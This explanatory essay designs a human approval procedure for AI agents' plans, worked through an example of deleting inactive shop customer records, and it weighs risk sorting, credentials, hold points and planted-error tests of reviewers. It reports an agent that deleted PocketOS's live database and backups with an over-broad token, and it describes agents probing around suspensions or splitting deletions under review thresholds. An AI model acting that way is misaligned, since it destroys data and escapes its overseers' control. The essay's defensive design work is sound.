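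Testing the reviewers is also easier with AI agents. The Mainz researchers needed 16 months to plant 120 errors, and an industrial plant would need an empty pipe and a supervisor standing beside it to run such a test. Anthropic planted 1,053 by changing the text on a screen, so nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester decided. An organisation could do the same with its agents' plans to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. However, Anthropic's test used single commands and paid testers, and the closest equivalent for plans is a study in which people exchanged imaginary currency with an old model.

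## How could an approval step for agents' plans be built?

Nobody has tested this procedure. Each part comes from one of the three trades or from studies of software changes, and combining them for an AI agent is an inference. The parts may work less well together, and people could come to treat them as a formality, as they have with simpler checks.

In the example, a shop's customer service manager asks an agent to delete inactive customers' records from the live database. The manager is the requester and the agent is the executor. The approver is the engineer responsible for the database, because a manager who is wrong about which customers are inactive would probably approve a plan with the same mistake.

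| Step | Mainly borrowed from | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort plans by risk | IT | Company data on which code changes cause incidents |
| Let machines prove the preconditions | Permits | Accident investigations |
| Confirm the target from a separate source | Surgery and permits | Individual cases; experiments on other methods were disappointing |
| Stop again just before the deletion | Surgery | Planted errors, of which teams caught 54% |
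| Suspend if the record count changes | Permits | Written rules only |
| Check and close | Permits | Written rules and rough figures on leaks during restarts |

### The approval document

HSE suggests that one side of A4 might be enough for a permit, and an approver with five minutes needs something of similar length.

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | "Remove customers we've had no dealings with for three years" | Manager |
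| Target | Customer table in `shop-live`; no login, order or unpaid balance since 1 October 2023 | Live connection and the query itself |
| Record count | 4,812 of 96,300; none has an order or balance in finance's records since that date | Dry run and finance system |
| Method | Mark records as deleted, 500 at a time; remove nothing permanently | Agent |
| Proof that a backup restores | Monday night's backup restored to a spare server in 38 minutes on 13 October, with every record present | Restore log |
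| Clashes | Billing export reads the table until 05:40; marketing's import moved from 07:30 to 09:00 | Change schedule |
| Way back | Clear the deletion marks; took 6 minutes for 4,812 records on a copy; possible until 13 November | Test log |
| Suspend if | Any record joins the list, or more than 25 leave it | Approver |
| Valid | Wednesday 14 October, 07:00 to 08:00 | Approver |
| Approval | Database engineer, 13 October, 16:10 | Approver |

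The agent supplies only the method, and the facts come from other systems.

The method keeps the mistake reversible for a month. Marking a record hides it from staff and customers but leaves the data in place, and permanent removal in November will need a new approval. Atlassian adopted a similar recoverable stage after its outage. The backup is a fallback, since restoring the whole database would also erase every order placed since Monday night.

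### Sort the plans by risk

The deletion is one of 200 plans that the shop's agents submit that day. Suppose 4 are faulty and the approver has 100 minutes. If the approver spends 30 seconds on each plan and catches half of the faulty ones, 2 get through. These numbers are all invented.

If software picks out the 20 riskiest plans instead, the approver can spend five minutes on each. Suppose those 20 plans contain 80% of the faults, or 3.2 a day on average, and the approver catches 85% of those. The approver then catches 2.72 faults a day and misses 0.48. Another 0.8 are in plans nobody reads, so 1.28 are missed in total.

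Sorting catches more faults than quick reading only if the 20 plans contain more than about 59% of the faults. If their share is *s*, the approver catches 4 × 0.85 × *s* faults, compared with 2 by quick reading, and the two are equal when *s* is 2 ÷ 3.4.

At Meta, which owns Facebook, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested models that rank code changes by how likely they are to cause a severe fault, as described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. The 10% of changes that the model then in use ranked riskiest included 27.9% of those that caused one. The best language model they tried found 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, say that the company now tunes its model to meet goals such as catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. They give this as an example, so the measured result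 may differ.

| Way of choosing the 20 plans | Share of faults they hold | Caught per day | Missed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; 30 seconds on all 200 | All | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Invented figure | 80% | 2.72 | 1.28 |
| Meta's 2026 example | 60% | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Meta's best 2024 model | 42% | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Meta's 2024 production model | 28% | 0.95 | 3.05 |

By these figures, Meta's current sorting would roughly tie with quick reading, and the older models would make things worse. But the result depends just as much on how well quick reading works. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reading a plan for 30 seconds worked no better than that, the break-even share would drop to 16%, which every model in the table exceeds.

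Amazon's video service reports a higher figure in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), where the best model found 83% of risky code changes on average across two datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of risky changes found with the share of flagged changes that were risky, was 0.81, which implies that about four in five flagged changes were risky. In the shop, at most 4 of the 20 flagged plans can be faulty. Risky changes were therefore probably much more common in Amazon's data than in the shop's queue, so the 83% may not carry over to the shop.

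A fixed rule can send every plan that deletes live customer data to a person, so a model doesn't need to score the deletion. Anthropic argues for automatic approval of most commands but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Plans that no person reads still need automated checks. Meta lets some AI-written changes go live without human review, on conditions that include no incidents from that type of job for 60 days. This looks like the reasoning that misled Rogers, but Rogers dropped later checks because of a good record, while Meta still requires each change to pass its own risk score and a review by a language model. Meta also sets a daily limit for each type of job. Adams and colleagues report that the changes this system reviews cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The difference is less impressive than it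 sounds, because the system selects safe changes to begin with.

### Let machines prove the preconditions

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, which draws on the founder's account, says the agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this with an access token intended for a limited purpose, but the token had broad permissions. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the database. The most recent restore point was months old.

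Plan review would not have helped, because nobody had planned a deletion. The database itself has to block any deletion that lacks approval. In the shop's procedure, approval produces a temporary credential that can only set the deletion mark on the listed records. The credential serves the same purpose as the locks in a permit system. It expires at 08:00, so nobody has to notice that the approval has ended.

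The system should not show the plan to the approver until it has proved the preconditions, much as a permit's issuer needs proof of isolation before signing. For this deletion, it has to confirm that:

- somebody or something has restored the backup within the last day, and the records match the originals;
- the agent's credentials can't reach the place where the backup is stored;
- the way back has worked on a copy with the full number of records.

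The evidence for this step comes from accidents such as the Ciniza fire, which show why such tests matter but not how many failures they prevent. An automated test also checks only what someone specified. A restore test that only counts records would pass even if every phone number in the backup were blank, so the system should compare the contents as well.

### Confirm the target from another source

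Suppose the agent's first draft took "inactive" to mean that the customer had not logged in to the website for three years, and listed 6,140 records. But 1,328 of those customers order by phone and never log in. The agent's summary, "delete customers with no activity for three years", would match the manager's request almost word for word.

The approver can find the mistake by comparing the list with finance's order records. Someone other than the agent should write that comparison once and save it as a report, and the approver should open the report directly, not through a link from the agent. The corrected list has 4,812 records.

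A random sample of 20 records would almost certainly have exposed this mistake too, but it could easily miss a smaller one. If only 48 of the 4,812 records were wrong, the sample would have an 18% chance of including any of them.

Reading the agent's own account more carefully seems to help less. In an early study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who checked the agent's log of steps missed small errors that mattered. A new display, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The added confidence may well make approval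 worse if it stops an unsure approver from asking a colleague.

An approval step could also make approvers answer questions about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did five writing tasks with AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

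The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty output least often, significantly less than those given what-if questions but not significantly less than those given no questions. The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between participants, its members had lower odds of a correct judgement than people without questions. The shop could still ask the approver what the plan assumes about customers who never log in, which takes seconds, but the study gives little reason to rely on this question.

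So the case for a separate source rests mostly on incidents such as the Fresno knee operation and Atlassian's deletion.

### Stop again just before the deletion

The approver signs on Tuesday afternoon, and the agent starts about 15 hours later. At Deer Park, the crew opened the wrong pipe about eight hours after the site walk, with no operator present. The procedure therefore includes a hold point at 07:00, when the approver is at work. The system releases the credential only after the approver types the name of the database and the approved number of records. The screen doesn't display either answer, so the approver can't simply agree to what is shown.

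Answering might also become a habit. The surgical teams in Mainz went through every item and still missed almost half of the planted errors, so the person's answer shouldn't be the only check. The system also runs the query again and compares the result with the approved list, record by record. Comparing only the totals would miss a change where one customer leaves the list and another joins it.

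Because the plan uses a fixed date, 1 October 2023, customers can leave the list by logging in again, but nobody should be able to join it. If a colleague imports 6,000 customers from another shop overnight with blank last-login dates, and the query treats blanks as old, the list jumps to more than 10,000. From the rise, the approver can tell that something has happened to the data since Tuesday. If the plan had said "in the last three years", the list would grow a little every day, and a small rise would be normal.

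The shop's document allows up to 25 customers to drop off the list before the job is suspended. A simpler rule would suspend the job if the count changed at all, but if about ten of these customers come back on a typical day, that would stop nearly every sound run, and people would learn to override it. On Wednesday nine have returned, so the system takes them off the list and the agent marks the other 4,803.

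If the job is suspended, the credential stops working, and the agent may propose a new plan but can't change the approved one. These rules come from permits to work. SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 12* allows only the permit's authorised originator to amend or cancel it when the work changes, and the form in Humber Teaching NHS Foundation Trust's *Permit to work certificate Estates* has a section for cancelling a permit because the work has changed. Neither source gives figures on how well this works. Anthropic's automated check hands decisions back to the user after it has blocked an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The shop could use a similar limit for an agent that keeps looking for a way around the suspension.

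### Check the result and close the job

In the closing steps of Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work Flow Chart* (2025), an officer inspects the worksite and reviews the completed paperwork with the person in charge before cancelling the permit. The person in charge also locks and tags any equipment that isn't fit to return to service.

For the deletion, the approver queries the database to see how many records now carry the mark and whether any of them was not on the list. The agent's report that it has finished doesn't count as evidence. If a batch failed halfway, the approver records which customers it affected and who will deal with them. The approver also confirms that the credential no longer works and tells marketing that its import can go ahead.

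These checks can't reveal that the shop chose the wrong customers. Neither can a small first batch followed by a pause, because someone who orders once a year won't notice a missing account within an hour. The month before permanent removal tests the choice by giving customers more time to notice. Staff who take phone orders need a way to report a missing customer, and the approver should see the number of reports before deciding on the November deletion.

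### Measure how many faults the approver catches

To estimate the catch rate, the shop can take a real plan, introduce one error and put it in the approver's queue. The error might be the wrong database name, or a restore log from last month. If the approver accepts the plan, the system issues a credential that grants no access, so the plan can't run. The system then notifies the approver that the plan was a test.

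Suppose the shop plants 20 errors in a month and the approver catches 14. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%, which includes the 85% assumed earlier. The interval is too wide to show whether sorting is worthwhile. If the 20 riskiest plans hold 3.2 of the day's 4 faults, the approver has to catch more than 62.5% of those 3.2 to beat quick reading, which would catch 2, and the interval includes rates above and below 62.5%. After a year at the same rate, with 168 of 240 caught, it would narrow to about 64% to 76%, all above the threshold. Before changing the procedure, the shop would also have to plant errors in the quick reviews for a while, because their 50% catch rate is a guess too.

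The planted errors in this queue are mainly for measurement. About 16% of the 20 riskiest plans are faulty even without them, so the approver should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than someone who reads all 200.

Approvers may learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images containing fictitious threats. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fictitious threats, but they could be catching a smaller share of real ones if they recognise some of the fakes.

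The same thing could inflate the shop's figure. If 7 of the 20 planted errors were obvious fakes and the approver caught them all, the approver caught only 7 of the 13 convincing ones, or 54%. Copying faults from past incidents should make the tests more realistic. Before using the planted plans, the shop could also ask another engineer to pick them out from a mix of planted and real ones.

### Cost, false alarms and misrouted plans

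The approver's 100 minutes a day are probably the smaller part of the work. Somebody also has to build the restore test, the temporary credentials and the comparison with finance's records. A company that deletes customer records every week can reuse them each time. One that does so twice a year might do better to fill in the same document by hand and have the engineer run the deletion. The manual alternative gets worse as volume rises. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

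Reviewers will also stop some sound plans, but sorting plans by risk reduces how many. Suppose the approver wrongly stops one sound plan in ten. An approver who reads only the 20 riskiest plans each day would stop about 1.7 sound plans and 2.7 faulty ones, so about three in five objections would be right. If the approver quickly read all 200 plans instead, they would stop about 20 sound plans and 2 faulty ones, and requesters would soon assume that any objection was a mistake.

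Automated checks can cause the same problem. If every plan has to pass six checks and each check wrongly fails 1% of sound plans, together they block about 12 sound plans a day. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a refusal by the automated check. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work", but doesn't say how many refusals were mistaken.

Misrouting is more dangerous because nobody reads the plan. A deletion described as "tidy up old accounts" could end up among the 180 plans that skip the approver. The agent's description therefore shouldn't influence the sorting, and the database should refuse the deletion if the plan arrives without a credential. The plan would then fail without doing harm, and someone would investigate.

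Adding more fixed rules also has drawbacks. Meta once had experts choose parts of its code that engineers could not change during busy periods. According to Abreu and colleagues, the list needed constant updating by hand and blocked harmless edits, such as a change to a comment. A few rules for actions that are hard to undo are easier to maintain.

If only deletions of 100 or more records need a person's approval, an agent could delete all 4,812 in 49 batches of 99 or fewer. It might do this without intending to avoid review, because working in small batches is normal practice. The limit should therefore apply to an agent's total deletions in a day, however many plans it submits.
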